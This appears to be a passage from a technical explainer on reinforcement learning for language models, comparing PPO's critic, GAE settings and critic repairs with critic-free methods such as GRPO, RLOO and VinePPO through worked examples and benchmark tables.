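| Token | Prediction before it | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.36 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The second token might be an arithmetic slip that the third one corrects. The response still succeeded, so the final reward doesn't reflect the slip. Only the drop in the critic's estimate from 0.6 to 0.3 does. At $\lambda=0$, that drop gives the token a negative advantage, and PPO makes it less likely. At $\lambda=1$, the token's advantage is 0.4, so PPO makes the slip more likely, although it reinforces the tokens on either side more strongly.

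If the critic predicted 0.5 throughout, the advantages would be 0, 0, 0 and 0.5 at $\lambda=0$, and 0.5 for every token at $\lambda=1$. Methods without a critic also give every token in a response the same advantage. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for example, generates several responses to a prompt and bases each response's advantage on how its reward compares with the group's average. How well PPO assigns credit to individual tokens therefore depends on how accurate its critic is.

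Training without a critic may still distinguish between token positions to some extent. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* that gradients passing backwards through attention carry some information about later rewards to earlier positions. Their derivation starts from a continuous approximation of token sampling.

### The tradeoff between bias and variance

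A mistake can get an advantage of 0.4 in one sample even though its average advantage is negative. The critic estimates that 30% of continuations after the mistake succeed. At $\lambda=1$, the mistake gets an advantage of $1-0.6=0.4$ when the continuation succeeds and $0-0.6=-0.6$ when it fails. The average is $0.3\times0.4+0.7\times(-0.6)=-0.3$, the same as at $\lambda=0$.

At $\lambda=1$, the slip's advantage has a standard deviation of about 0.46, so estimating its average with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 84 rollouts that contain the slip. At $\lambda=0$ with an accurate critic, one such rollout is enough. This difference is the main reason to expect a critic to save rollouts.

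An inaccurate critic can undo this gain in sample efficiency. Suppose its prediction doesn't reflect the slip and is still 0.6 before the third token. At $\lambda=0$, the slip's advantage is then 0 in every rollout, and more rollouts don't help until the critic improves. This lasting error is called bias. At $\lambda=1$, the slip's average advantage is still −0.3, because the calculation uses the observed reward instead of the faulty prediction. Values of $\lambda$ in between give less variance than $\lambda=1$ but introduce some bias.

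At $\lambda=1$, even a wrong prediction before the slip does no harm on average. If the critic predicted 0.2 there instead of 0.6, every token the policy might choose at that point would have an advantage 0.4 higher. The probabilities of those tokens must sum to 1, so a uniform push has no net effect. For any prediction $b$ that doesn't depend on the chosen token,

$$\sum_{y_t}\pi_\theta(y_t)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t)\,b=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_{y_t}\pi_\theta(y_t)=0$$

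where each probability is conditional on the prompt and earlier tokens. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, point out that this holds for the average update, not for each batch. In a finite batch the critic's errors add noise, and over several passes they can also change which tokens PPO clips. A bad critic at $\lambda=1$ therefore mostly wastes rollouts, while at lower settings it can also steer the policy in the wrong direction.

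### When the reward fades before reaching the early tokens

GAE weights the final reward by $\lambda^m$ when computing the advantage of a token $m$ positions earlier. At $\lambda=0.95$, the weight is 0.60 for $m=10$, 0.08 for $m=50$, 0.006 for $m=100$ and about $5\times10^{-23}$ for $m=1{,}000$. The 0.95 setting comes from simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode. A language model working on a competition maths problem may write thousands of tokens before it receives any reward.

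This fading wouldn't matter much with an accurate critic, because its predictions would already contain the information in the reward. But ordinary PPO trains the critic with the same formula. The critic's target at each token is $A_t+V_t$, so at $\lambda=0.95$ the targets for early tokens consist almost entirely of its own predictions. If those predictions are wrong, the reward does little to correct them.

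Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trained a model with PPO on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for US high-school students. A rule-based checker supplied the rewards. The model's scores fell as soon as training began, and its responses became much shorter. The checker was unlikely to be biased towards short answers, so the researchers examined the advantages, and found that earlier tokens had larger positive advantages.

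They traced the pattern to the common practice of starting the critic as a copy of the reward model. A reward model learns to score complete responses and tends to give unfinished ones low scores. When it is used as a critic, its predictions therefore rise as a response gets longer, and GAE credits the tokens for every rise. Suppose the real chance of success is 0.5 throughout, but the critic predicts 0.1 at the start and 0.5 near the end. The 0.4 rise becomes undeserved credit for the tokens in between, and the earliest tokens get the most because their sums include more of the later rises.

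Yuan and colleagues' value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO) makes two changes. Before PPO starts, developers generate responses from the fixed policy and train the critic on the rewards those responses receive until its predictions settle. During PPO, they use a different $\lambda$ for each network. The critic trains with $\lambda=1$, so its target at every token is the observed reward and doesn't depend on its own predictions. The policy keeps $\lambda=0.95$ to reduce variance, and its advantages still depend heavily on the critic's predictions.

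VC-PPO raised the AIME score from 5.6 to 49.0. Yuan and colleagues removed one change at a time and found that VC-PPO needed both. Pretraining the critic uses additional responses, and a count of rollouts should include them. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment in which critic pretraining used about 205,000 responses, as many as the policy's training.

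*VAPO* (2025), also from ByteDance, keeps both changes and adjusts the policy's $\lambda$ to the length $l$ of each response:

$$\lambda_{\text{policy}}=1-\frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets GAE's horizon as a fraction of the response's length. With $\alpha=0.5$, for example, a response of 100 tokens gets $\lambda=0.98$ and one of 10,000 tokens gets $\lambda=0.9998$. In both cases the final reward reaches the first token with a weight of about 0.13. With a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95, the weight would be 0.006 for the shorter response and effectively zero for the longer one.

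Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 60.4 on AIME 2024 after 5,000 training steps with this method. It scored about 5 with plain PPO and about 50 with DAPO, a critic-free method. The changes to the critic don't account for the whole improvement over plain PPO, because *VAPO* also loosens the upper clipping limit, weights every token in a batch equally, adds a loss that directly raises the probability of correct responses, and samples several responses per prompt. Its ablations support keeping these techniques alongside the critic changes.

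Later tests by other groups found much smaller benefits. Shan and colleagues ran VC-PPO three times on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it averaged 50.9% on six maths benchmarks, against 50.0% for GRPO. Wang and colleagues compared a version of VAPO with plain PPO. VAPO scored 32.0% and PPO 34.6% on a 4-billion-parameter model, and VAPO scored 37.6% and PPO 37.5% on an 8-billion-parameter one. But their plain PPO already used $\lambda=1$, so its rewards didn't fade. Much of the original improvement probably came from fixing a setup badly suited to long responses.

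All of these experiments used pass-or-fail rewards from programs that check maths answers. A learned reward model gives graded scores, often to much shorter responses, so these methods may help less when the training data comes from human comparisons. The 2026 work on critics has the same limitation, since all its training rewards came from maths checkers or from running code.

### Why predictions go flat

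Using $\lambda=1$ for the critic stops the reward from fading, but gives every token in a response the same target. Li and colleagues found that critics trained this way make nearly the same prediction throughout a response, a problem they call value flattening. They took 64 responses from a maths model, stopped each at 19 points, and had the policy finish it 128 to 256 times from each point. The estimated chance of success often changed sharply between neighbouring points, while the critic's prediction hardly changed. Over training, the critic got better at distinguishing successful responses from failed ones, but its predictions varied less within each response.

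Part of the explanation is in the loss. For a response of $n$ tokens whose predictions average $\mu$, it splits into two parts:

$$\text{loss}=(R-\mu)^2+\operatorname{Var}(V_1,\dots,V_n)$$

The second part is the variance of the predictions within the response, so the loss penalizes any change from token to token. In the four-token example, the average prediction is 0.575 and the loss is $0.181+0.047=0.228$. A critic that predicted 0.575 at every token would have a lower loss on this response, 0.181, even though its predictions would not change at the slip.

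Over enough responses, the sharper critic should still be more accurate, because responses that reach the 0.3 point fail more often. But long responses rarely repeat each other word for word, so the critic usually trains on each partial response only once and has to generalize from similar ones. Li and colleagues also found that neighbouring positions, which share almost all their text, produce very similar gradients. Training on every token therefore makes thousands of near-duplicate updates that pull neighbouring predictions together. The same flattening appeared in FrozenLake, a simple game in which a player crosses a grid without falling into holes, and it got worse as the grid grew.

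The same reasoning applies whenever the tokens of a response share one target, even if the reward isn't 1 or 0. Critics trained on a reward model's scores therefore probably flatten too, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

The proposed remedy, sparse PPO (SP³O), trains the critic at only three points in each response (30%, 60% and 90% of the way through), plus a fourth at 95% in responses of at least 6,144 tokens. The critic still makes predictions at every token for use in training the policy. Measured against Monte Carlo estimates, its squared error was 36% lower than the ordinary critic's at the first point, 11% lower at the second and 21% lower at the third. On a 4-billion-parameter model, average maths accuracy rose from 37.6% to 45.6%.

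Training at up to eight points worked about as well as three, but most of the benefit disappeared at 16 or 64. Three randomly placed points gave 36.6% accuracy, slightly worse than ordinary PPO. The proposed explanation does not easily account for this, since three random points in a long response are also few and usually far apart. Covering the ending may matter more than that explanation implies. Without the extra point at 95%, accuracy was 44.1% and the rate of repetitive output rose from 1% to 18%.

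### Critics that reason before they score

An ordinary critic reads a partial response once and outputs a number. Shan and colleagues doubt that one pass is enough computation. Judging a half-finished solution can require working through the remaining steps, but a transformer can do only a fixed number of sequential operations in one pass. They cite proofs that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no such network can compute some value functions. Those proofs concern specially constructed problems, so they don't establish how hard it is to judge ordinary maths responses.

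Their experiment gives more direct evidence. They kept the policy fixed and trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success, with ten training runs per size. The larger critics were no more accurate than the smaller ones, and results varied widely between runs of the same size.

An alternative, the generative critic, writes a short analysis and then rates the chance of success from 0 to 10. It rates a response once per segment of about 120 tokens and writes about 300 tokens each time. Its prompt also includes the policy's size and recent average success rate, because even a capable judge can't predict how a policy will do without knowing how good it is. GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 0.164 when given only the problem and the partial solution, and 0.129 with the added information. An 8-billion-parameter critic reached 0.051 after supervised training on GPT-5's analyses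 and reinforcement learning on real outcomes.

Unlike ordinary critics, generative critics became more accurate as they got larger. They were also better at comparing options, which matters more for assigning credit than the exact value of a prediction. Shan and colleagues had both kinds of critic pick the best of eight possible next segments. The ordinary critic was right 20% of the time and the generative one 33%, where guessing would give 12.5%. Each training iteration with the generative critic took about 2.1 times as much computation as ordinary PPO.

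A critic can also use information that is hidden from the policy, in which case researchers call it a privileged critic. For example, developers can give it a reference solution so that it can compare the policy's steps with a correct answer. The policy runs without the critic after training, so it doesn't need the solution then. The solution is also fixed before the policy chooses a token, so at $\lambda=1$ using it in the critic's predictions doesn't bias the policy gradient. The approach suits maths problems with known solutions better than requests such as replying to an annoyed customer, where many different responses could be good.

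### Learning the changes directly

Since credit depends on how the critic's predictions change, Wang and colleagues tested whether critics at least get the direction of change right. The ordinary critic agreed with Monte Carlo estimates on the direction of 50.3% of changes early in training and 45.9% at the end, no better than chance. In one response, the policy wrongly claimed that an equation had only one solution. The Monte Carlo estimate of its chance of success fell by 0.99, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.04.

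Their method, tracking-value PPO (TPPO), has the critic output a change at each token instead of a fresh prediction. Probabilities can't simply be added together, but their log-odds can. With a pass-or-fail reward, Bayes' rule gives

$$\operatorname{logit}V_{t+1}-\operatorname{logit}V_t=\log\frac{P(y_t\mid R=1)}{P(y_t\mid R=0)},\qquad \operatorname{logit}V=\log\frac{V}{1-V}$$

where $V$ is the true value and both probabilities on the right are conditional on the text so far. In the four-token example, the slip takes the odds of success from 1.5 to 0.43. The policy is therefore 3.5 times as likely to write that token in responses that go on to fail as in responses that succeed.

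TPPO's critic keeps a running total of its outputs and converts it into a probability with a sigmoid. Outputs of 0, 0.41, −1.25 and 3.04 would reproduce the predictions 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9. Each output affects the current prediction and every later one, so training adjusts it using the errors in all of them. Neighbouring tokens therefore receive slightly different training signals, even though the response has only one reward.

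The critic got the direction of changes right only modestly more often, although the policy improved much more. With the policy held fixed, the critic was correct for 52.7% of changes, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic trained with the same loss. During full training, its lead was 4 to 7 percentage points.

| Method | Model | Ordinary critic | Modified critic | GRPO, no critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
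| SP³O | Qwen3-4B-Base | 37.6 | 45.6 | 39.3 |
| SP³O | Qwen3-8B-Base | 48.5 | 50.5 | 47.9 |
| Generative critic | Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.9 | 51.9 | 50.0 |
| TPPO | Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.6 | 41.6 | 35.4 |
| TPPO | Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.5 | 45.9 | 38.5 |

The numbers are average accuracy on maths benchmarks, in percent. The generative critic's result comes from a single run, while the two results it is compared with are each averaged over three runs. Its one-point lead over VC-PPO is therefore hard to interpret, especially as individual VC-PPO runs ranged from 50.4% to 51.2%.

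The table also shows that results depend heavily on the rest of the training setup. Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues started from the same 8-billion-parameter model and measured nearly the same accuracy before training, on almost identical sets of benchmarks. Yet ordinary PPO reached 48.5% in one study and 37.5% in the other. This 11-point gap is larger than the gain from any modified critic, and TPPO's 45.9% is lower than the 48.5% the other group got with ordinary PPO. The two groups used different training problems, which may explain some of the gap.

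TPPO's gains may also have causes other than better credit for individual tokens. Its policy updates were smaller, and its responses stayed more varied. Wang and colleagues report that the signs of the advantages agreed with the Monte Carlo reference 15 to 20 points more often than under ordinary PPO. But with a reward of 1 or 0 and $\lambda=1$, any prediction strictly between 0 and 1 gives every token in a successful response a positive advantage and every token in a failed one a negative advantage. TPPO's sigmoid keeps its predictions in that range, while an ordinary critic can predict values outside it, so some of the improved agreement may come from the restricted range rather than from locating mistakes. Adding a sigmoid and the matching loss to an ordinary critic improved PPO, but TPPO still did better.

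The method also worked on programming tasks, where running the code determined the reward. With a 9-billion-parameter model, TPPO scored an average of 7 points higher than PPO across five benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, one of the five, ordinary PPO lowered the model's score from 61.9% to 57.6%, while TPPO raised it to 73.1%. But TPPO's formula uses the critic's value as a probability of success, so it doesn't directly apply to a reward model that can give a response a score like 1.5.

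## Whether the critic reduces the number of responses needed

In the maths experiments on repaired critics, ordinary PPO and GRPO scored about the same. But a comparison at a single batch size can't show whether a critic reduces the number of rollouts needed, because the critic might help a lot with 16 rollouts per update and hardly at all with 4,000.

### Replacing the critic with a group average

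A score of 1.5 may be excellent for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one. PPO compares the score with the critic's prediction, while group-based methods such as GRPO compare it with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each reward with the average of the others in its group. For $G$ responses with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, response $i$ gets the advantage

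$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to reduce the resources that PPO needs, subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation $s$:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s}$$

Here is what the two formulas give for groups of four.

| Rewards | RLOO advantages | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, −0.33, −0.33, −0.33 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
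| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.67, 0.67, −0.67, −0.67 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 1.51, 1.50, 1.50, 1.49 | 0.013, 0, 0, −0.013 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In a group of four, leaving a response out of its own average only multiplies every advantage by 4/3. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more. In the third row, the reward model gives four responses nearly identical scores, and GRPO turns a difference of 0.01 into an advantage of 1.41. If that difference is only an error in the reward model, GRPO still reinforces the higher-scoring response about as strongly as a real success.

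Both critic-free methods give every token in a response the same advantage, even an arithmetic slip that a later token corrects. Responses with the slip fail more often than responses without it, so over many rollouts the updates can still go in the right direction on average. However, this takes more rollouts than it would with a critic.

When all $G$ responses in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes to the update only through the KL term (*Rewarding the Unlikely*, 2025). With a pass-or-fail reward and a success rate of $p$, this happens with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. For groups of four, that is 12.5% at $p=0.5$ and 66% at $p=0.9$. *Rewarding the Unlikely* uses a common fix, which is to keep generating until there are enough responses with nonzero advantages to fill a batch. This saves updates, but the policy still has to generate the discarded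 responses.

A critic helps reduce the number of responses needed on easy prompts. If it predicts a reward of 0.9, a successful response still gets an advantage of about 0.1, and a failed one gets −0.9. The critic helps much less when success is rare, because it learns from the same rewards, which then include almost no successes.

### The 2024 argument that RLHF can do without a critic

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* that PPO solves a problem that language models mostly don't have. Reinforcement learning researchers developed critics for policies that start from random behaviour, where rewards vary widely and a few bad updates can ruin training. A fine-tuned language model is already competent, and at each step it puts most of its probability on a few tokens. If its gradients aren't very noisy to begin with, a critic adds bias to reduce noise that was doing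 little harm.

RLHF may not need to treat each token as a separate decision. The reward model scores only the complete response, and the only effect of choosing a token is to add it to the text. The whole response can therefore be treated as one action with one reward, so there are no partial responses whose eventual reward a critic would need to predict.

The experiments used learned reward models, as in ordinary RLHF. Pythia (6.9 billion parameters) was trained on Reddit summarization data and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogue data, and Llama (7 billion) on the dialogue data. In PPO runs with Llama, the reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0, so the settings that relied most on the critic did worst. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average, and removing it did no harm.

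GPT-4 then compared the final models' responses with reference responses from the datasets. The scores are the percentage of comparisons each method won.

| Method | Critic | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | No | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two responses per prompt | No | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE with a running average | No | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
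| Policy gradient with $\lambda=1$ | Yes | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | Yes | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | No | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO's lead over PPO is weak evidence about whether a critic reduces the number of responses needed, because RLOO generated two or four responses to each prompt. The two middle rows, REINFORCE and PPO, are a better comparison because neither method needs more than one. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, here compares each reward with the average of all rewards so far in training, whatever the prompt. This crude baseline did at least as well as PPO's trained critic in all three settings.

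PPO's 32% on Llama probably understates what the algorithm can do. Its responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four responses, so something had apparently gone wrong in training. Yuan and colleagues later saw PPO's responses shrink in a similar way on maths problems and traced it to a badly initialized critic. Ahmadian and colleagues did not look into the cause in their own experiments, check GPT-4's verdicts against human judges, or study reward over-optimization. Their experiments also used short responses. If the argument against the critic depends on gradients not being very noisy, it could be wrong for responses of thousands of tokens.

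### Less noise or a better direction

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most thorough comparison so far. It measures how close each method's update comes to the true policy gradient, the direction of parameter change that raises the expected reward fastest, using the cosine of the angle between the two. A cosine of 1 means the update points in exactly the right direction, and 0 means it is no better than a random direction. The comparison ignores the update's length because common optimizers such as AdamW largely remove it.

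Two numbers describe a method. Its alignment $c$ is the cosine between its average update and the true gradient, so it measures the error that remains however many rollouts one collects. Its noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of the estimate from one rollout, divided by the squared length of the average estimate. For a batch of $B$ rollouts, the expected cosine is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

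The cosine is the length of the update's component along the true gradient divided by the length of the whole update. Noise is equally likely to push the update towards the true gradient or away from it, so on average it leaves that component unchanged. But it multiplies the squared length of the whole update by $1+\nu/B$, which lowers the cosine. A larger batch shrinks $\nu/B$, but it cannot raise the cosine above $c$.

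Suppose PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 500, while GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 2,000. With 100 rollouts per batch, the expected cosine is 0.33 for PPO and 0.22 for GRPO. With 10,000, it is 0.78 for PPO and 0.91 for GRPO. GRPO overtakes PPO at about 2,200 rollouts per batch. If PPO relies less on its critic, with an alignment of 0.98 and a noise scale of 1,500, its expected cosine at 100 rollouts drops to 0.24, but GRPO doesn't overtake it until about 10,600 rollouts, and GRPO's lead beyond that is tiny.

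Response length enters through the noise scale. Without a baseline, the policy-gradient estimate from one rollout with a terminal reward is

$$\hat g=R\sum_{t=1}^{H}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $H$ is the number of tokens. Each token adds its own term to the sum, and the same reward multiplies them all. Given the text before it, a token's term averages zero, so the terms for different tokens are uncorrelated and their average squared lengths simply add up. If each one is at most $C$ and the reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance is at most $CH$, and

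$$\nu\le\frac{CH}{\|g\|^2}-1$$

where $g$ is the true gradient. A response ten times as long can therefore need a batch up to about ten times as large for the same cosine, provided the true gradient doesn't shrink as responses get longer. With rewards at every step that add up over the response, the total reward also grows with length, and the standard bound on the variance rises with $H^3$ instead.

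This is an upper bound, and it applies to the plain estimate rather than to GRPO or PPO. Wei and colleagues therefore measured noise scales in two simulated control tasks, Pendulum (swinging up and balancing a pole) and HalfCheetah (making a jointed figure run). Increasing the length 40-fold, from 5 actions to 200, raised GRPO's noise scale 41-fold in Pendulum, from 13 to 533, and 28-fold in HalfCheetah, from 144 to 4,032.

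The measurements also supported the formula for the cosine. Its median error was 0.015 in Pendulum and 0.003 in HalfCheetah, where a typical comparison used a reference gradient from about two million rollouts. In HalfCheetah, PPO always had the lower alignment, as the theory assumes, but it had the lower noise scale in only 66 of 90 comparisons, so a critic doesn't always reduce noise.

### More than 1,200 training runs

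Wei and colleagues did over 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They gave PPO and GRPO the same starting policy and the same rule for turning advantages into updates, so the methods differed mainly in how they estimated advantages. The shared rule excludes tokens whose probability ratio falls outside a set range, instead of clipping as PPO usually does. The language-model runs had no KL penalty.

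The maths experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on 10,000 problems with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. The agent experiments trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to complete tasks by running commands on a computer's command line, with rollouts of up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. In both settings, programs supplied the reward only at the end of the response or rollout.

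PPO used the length-adjusted $\lambda$ from *VAPO*, where a smaller $\alpha$ makes training rely more on the critic. For the first token of a long response, the final reward has a weight of about 0.00005 at $\alpha=0.1$, 0.14 at $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.51 at $\alpha=1.5$. The scores below are average percentages on five maths benchmarks and two command-line benchmarks.

| Task | Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
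|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Maths | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Maths | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Maths | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Maths | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Maths | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Command line | 128 | 29.1 | not run | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Command line | 512 | 32.9 | not run | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Command line | 2,048 | 38.9 | not run | 39.1 | 38.5 |

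In maths, the best PPO setting led GRPO by 2.7 points at a batch size of 4 and by 1.9 points at 16. For the agents, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the two smaller batch sizes, and the methods tied at 2,048. The setting that relied most on the critic, $\alpha=0.1$, gained little beyond a batch size of 64 and was behind GRPO at 1,024. The cosine formula predicts this pattern for a method with little noise and poor alignment.

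The longer the task, the larger the batch size GRPO needed to overtake PPO. In Pendulum with $\alpha=0.1$, GRPO took the lead at a batch size of 4 with 5 actions, at 256 with 25 actions and at 65,536 with 200 actions. In HalfCheetah with 200 actions, PPO was still ahead at a batch size of 65,536 with either of the higher values of $\alpha$.

The critic helped even when PPO didn't rely on its intermediate predictions. In the control tasks, PPO with $\lambda=1$ scored within 0.004 of PPO with $\alpha=1.5$ at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1. At $\lambda=1$, the critic only supplies the prediction that PPO subtracts from the final reward. Ahmadian and colleagues therefore seem to have been right to prefer a high $\lambda$, but a critic can still be worth having at that setting.

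### Counting the rollouts saved

The number of rollouts in a full run is the batch size times the number of updates (800 in maths, 200 for the agents). A short period of critic training before PPO began took another 3,200 rollouts in maths and 16,000 for the agents. The table matches runs with similar scores.

| Task | Method and batch size | Score | Rollouts in training | Including critic pretraining |
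|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | PPO (α = 0.5), 16 | 45.2 | 12,800 | 16,000 |
| Maths | GRPO, 64 | 44.9 | 51,200 | 51,200 |
| Command line | PPO (α = 0.5), 128 | 33.8 | 25,600 | 41,600 |
| Command line | GRPO, 512 | 32.9 | 102,400 | 102,400 |
| Command line | PPO (α = 1.5), 512 | 38.8 | 102,400 | 118,400 |
| Command line | GRPO, 2,048 | 38.9 | 409,600 | 409,600 |

In each pair, PPO scored about the same as GRPO with 29% to 41% of the rollouts, even after counting critic pretraining. The saving disappears once batches are large enough for GRPO to match PPO with the same number of rollouts. At a batch size of 4,096 in maths, both methods used 3.3 million rollouts and scored within 0.1 points of each other at PPO's better settings.

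Compute follows the same pattern. Wei and colleagues estimate that the PPO agent at a batch size of 128 took 91 GPU-hours, and the GRPO agent that it matched took 342. These figures exclude critic pretraining, which took about 50 GPU-hours and served all the PPO agents. For a team training only one agent, including it would bring PPO's total to about 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less compute.

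These figures may overstate the savings from the critic. Every run in a given setting had the same number of updates, so GRPO could use more rollouts only through larger batches. A GRPO agent trained for 400 updates at a batch size of 128 would have used 51,200 rollouts, and nobody knows whether it would have matched PPO. The learning rate was also the same at every batch size, although larger batches often tolerate a higher one. Batch sizes rose by factors of four, so the matches between GRPO and PPO are only approximate.

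GRPO also had a handicap in the smallest maths batches. At a batch size of 4, it had to split its rollouts into two groups of two. If the policy solves a problem half the time, half of such groups have equal rewards and provide no signal. PPO could use the same four rollouts on four different problems, which is a real advantage of having a critic but is little evidence of how well the critic assigns credit to tokens. Group size matters less at a batch size of 4,096, where GRPO's groups of 16 were close to the best choice in Wei and colleagues' measurements.

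### How far the result reaches

The agent results come from one training run per method and batch size. The error margins Wei and colleagues report for them come from repeated evaluations of the same trained model, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs. PPO leads by 4 to 6 points at two batch sizes, so luck is a less likely explanation. Each maths result is an average of three runs. Each setting used only one small model, and much larger models might behave differently.

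The critics had information that the policy lacked. In maths they saw the correct answer and a solution, and for the agents they saw the grading tests and the intended final state of the computer. Removing this information in maths changed accuracy on the five benchmarks by at most 0.3 points, although the critic without it accounted for 53% of the variation in rewards at the last token, compared with 97% for the critic with it. That test used only $\alpha=1.5$ and batch sizes of 16 or more. There was no such test for the agents, where PPO's lead was largest.

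Applying the result to human feedback takes more guesswork because no run used a reward model. A reward model gives graded scores, so the responses in a group rarely all score the same, which should help GRPO. But when the scores are nearly equal, dividing by their standard deviation magnifies trivial differences. Wei and colleagues saw this in Pendulum with 25 actions and continuous rewards, where GRPO did worse with the division than without it. Ordinary chat responses are also much shorter than an agent's 65,536 tokens, so their gradients should be less noisy and a critic should save fewer responses. This fits the results of Ahmadian and colleagues, who used reward models and short responses.

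The runs provide little evidence about cases where success is rare, at least in maths, because before training, Wei and colleagues kept only problems that a related 3-billion-parameter model solved between one and four times in five attempts.

### Finer credit from extra rollouts

A group average estimates the policy's chance of success before it has written anything. Monte Carlo estimation does the same partway through a response, and *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) uses these estimates for training. It splits each maths solution into reasoning steps, generates nine continuations from the start of every step, and averages their rewards. Every token in a step gets the same advantage, which is the change in this average from the start of the step to its end.

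These estimates have no lasting bias, and more continuations make them less noisy. The critic they replaced was unreliable, even though it accounted for 70% to 90% of the variation in rewards, which normally indicates a well-trained critic. When Kazemnejad and colleagues had it choose the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training, so a critic can apparently learn which problems are easy without learning which steps are good.

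On two maths datasets, VinePPO was more accurate than PPO, GRPO and RLOO, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. Every method trained on 64 responses per problem, but VinePPO also generated additional continuations, about 90 for a ten-step solution, which it used only to estimate values. It therefore got more from each training response by generating far more text, and it saves rollouts only if the continuations are not counted.

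VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in less time. On the 7-billion-parameter model, each update took up to twice as long as PPO's, but VinePPO needed 2.8 times fewer updates and 1.5 times less time overall. On the smaller model, each update took up to five times as long, but it needed 9 times fewer updates and 3 times less time. It also didn't need PPO's critic, which took up 112 gigabytes of memory for the larger model.

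Most steps in a solution barely change the chance of success, so most of the continuations are wasted. *ProbePO* (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) samples a fixed number of continuations from a few points between reasoning steps where the policy is very unsure of its next token. In one setup, a whole group of responses gets 40 continuations, eight at each of five points.

ProbePO then uses the estimates to adjust GRPO's advantages. If a group's rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, GRPO gives a successful response an advantage of 1 at every token. Suppose one of eight continuations from the midpoint of that response succeeds. Eight is a small sample, so ProbePO pulls the estimate towards the group average, for example by adding four imaginary continuations with a reward of 0.5 each, which gives $(1+2)/12=0.25$. The estimated chance of success therefore falls from 0.5 to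 0.25 over the first half and rises to 1 over the second. With an adjustment weight of 0.5, the advantage becomes 0.5 in the first half and 1.5 in the second, so the average over the response is still 1.

Across three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, ProbePO beat GRPO by 1.7 to 2.9 points on average over six maths benchmarks. The extra continuations take time, but ProbePO still led by 1.95 points on the 4-billion-parameter model when both methods had equal training time. Placing the measurements at random, rather than where the policy was uncertain, lowered the score by 1.3 points, even though the policy's uncertainty is only a rough guide to where a choice matters (the correlation was about 0.27).

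Hu and colleagues also ran VinePPO on the 7-billion-parameter model. It used 10.7 times as many extra continuations per update as ProbePO and scored 17.3%, while ProbePO scored 19.3% in 76% less training time. Plain GRPO scored 17.6% on the same model and benchmarks, so measuring every step, as VinePPO does, brought no gain. This conflicts with Kazemnejad and colleagues' results and suggests that the benefit of measuring every step depends on the training setup.

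A critic predicts the expected reward without generating further responses, which is an advantage when one rollout takes dozens of turns on a live computer. With small batches and long tasks, it can probably cut PPO's rollouts by more than half. But PPO must still generate tens of thousands of responses, while DPO on a fixed dataset generates none. Results about critics therefore can't show whether PPO or DPO is more sample-efficient, because that depends on what each method can learn from the human comparisons.

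## DPO: fitting the policy to comparisons directly

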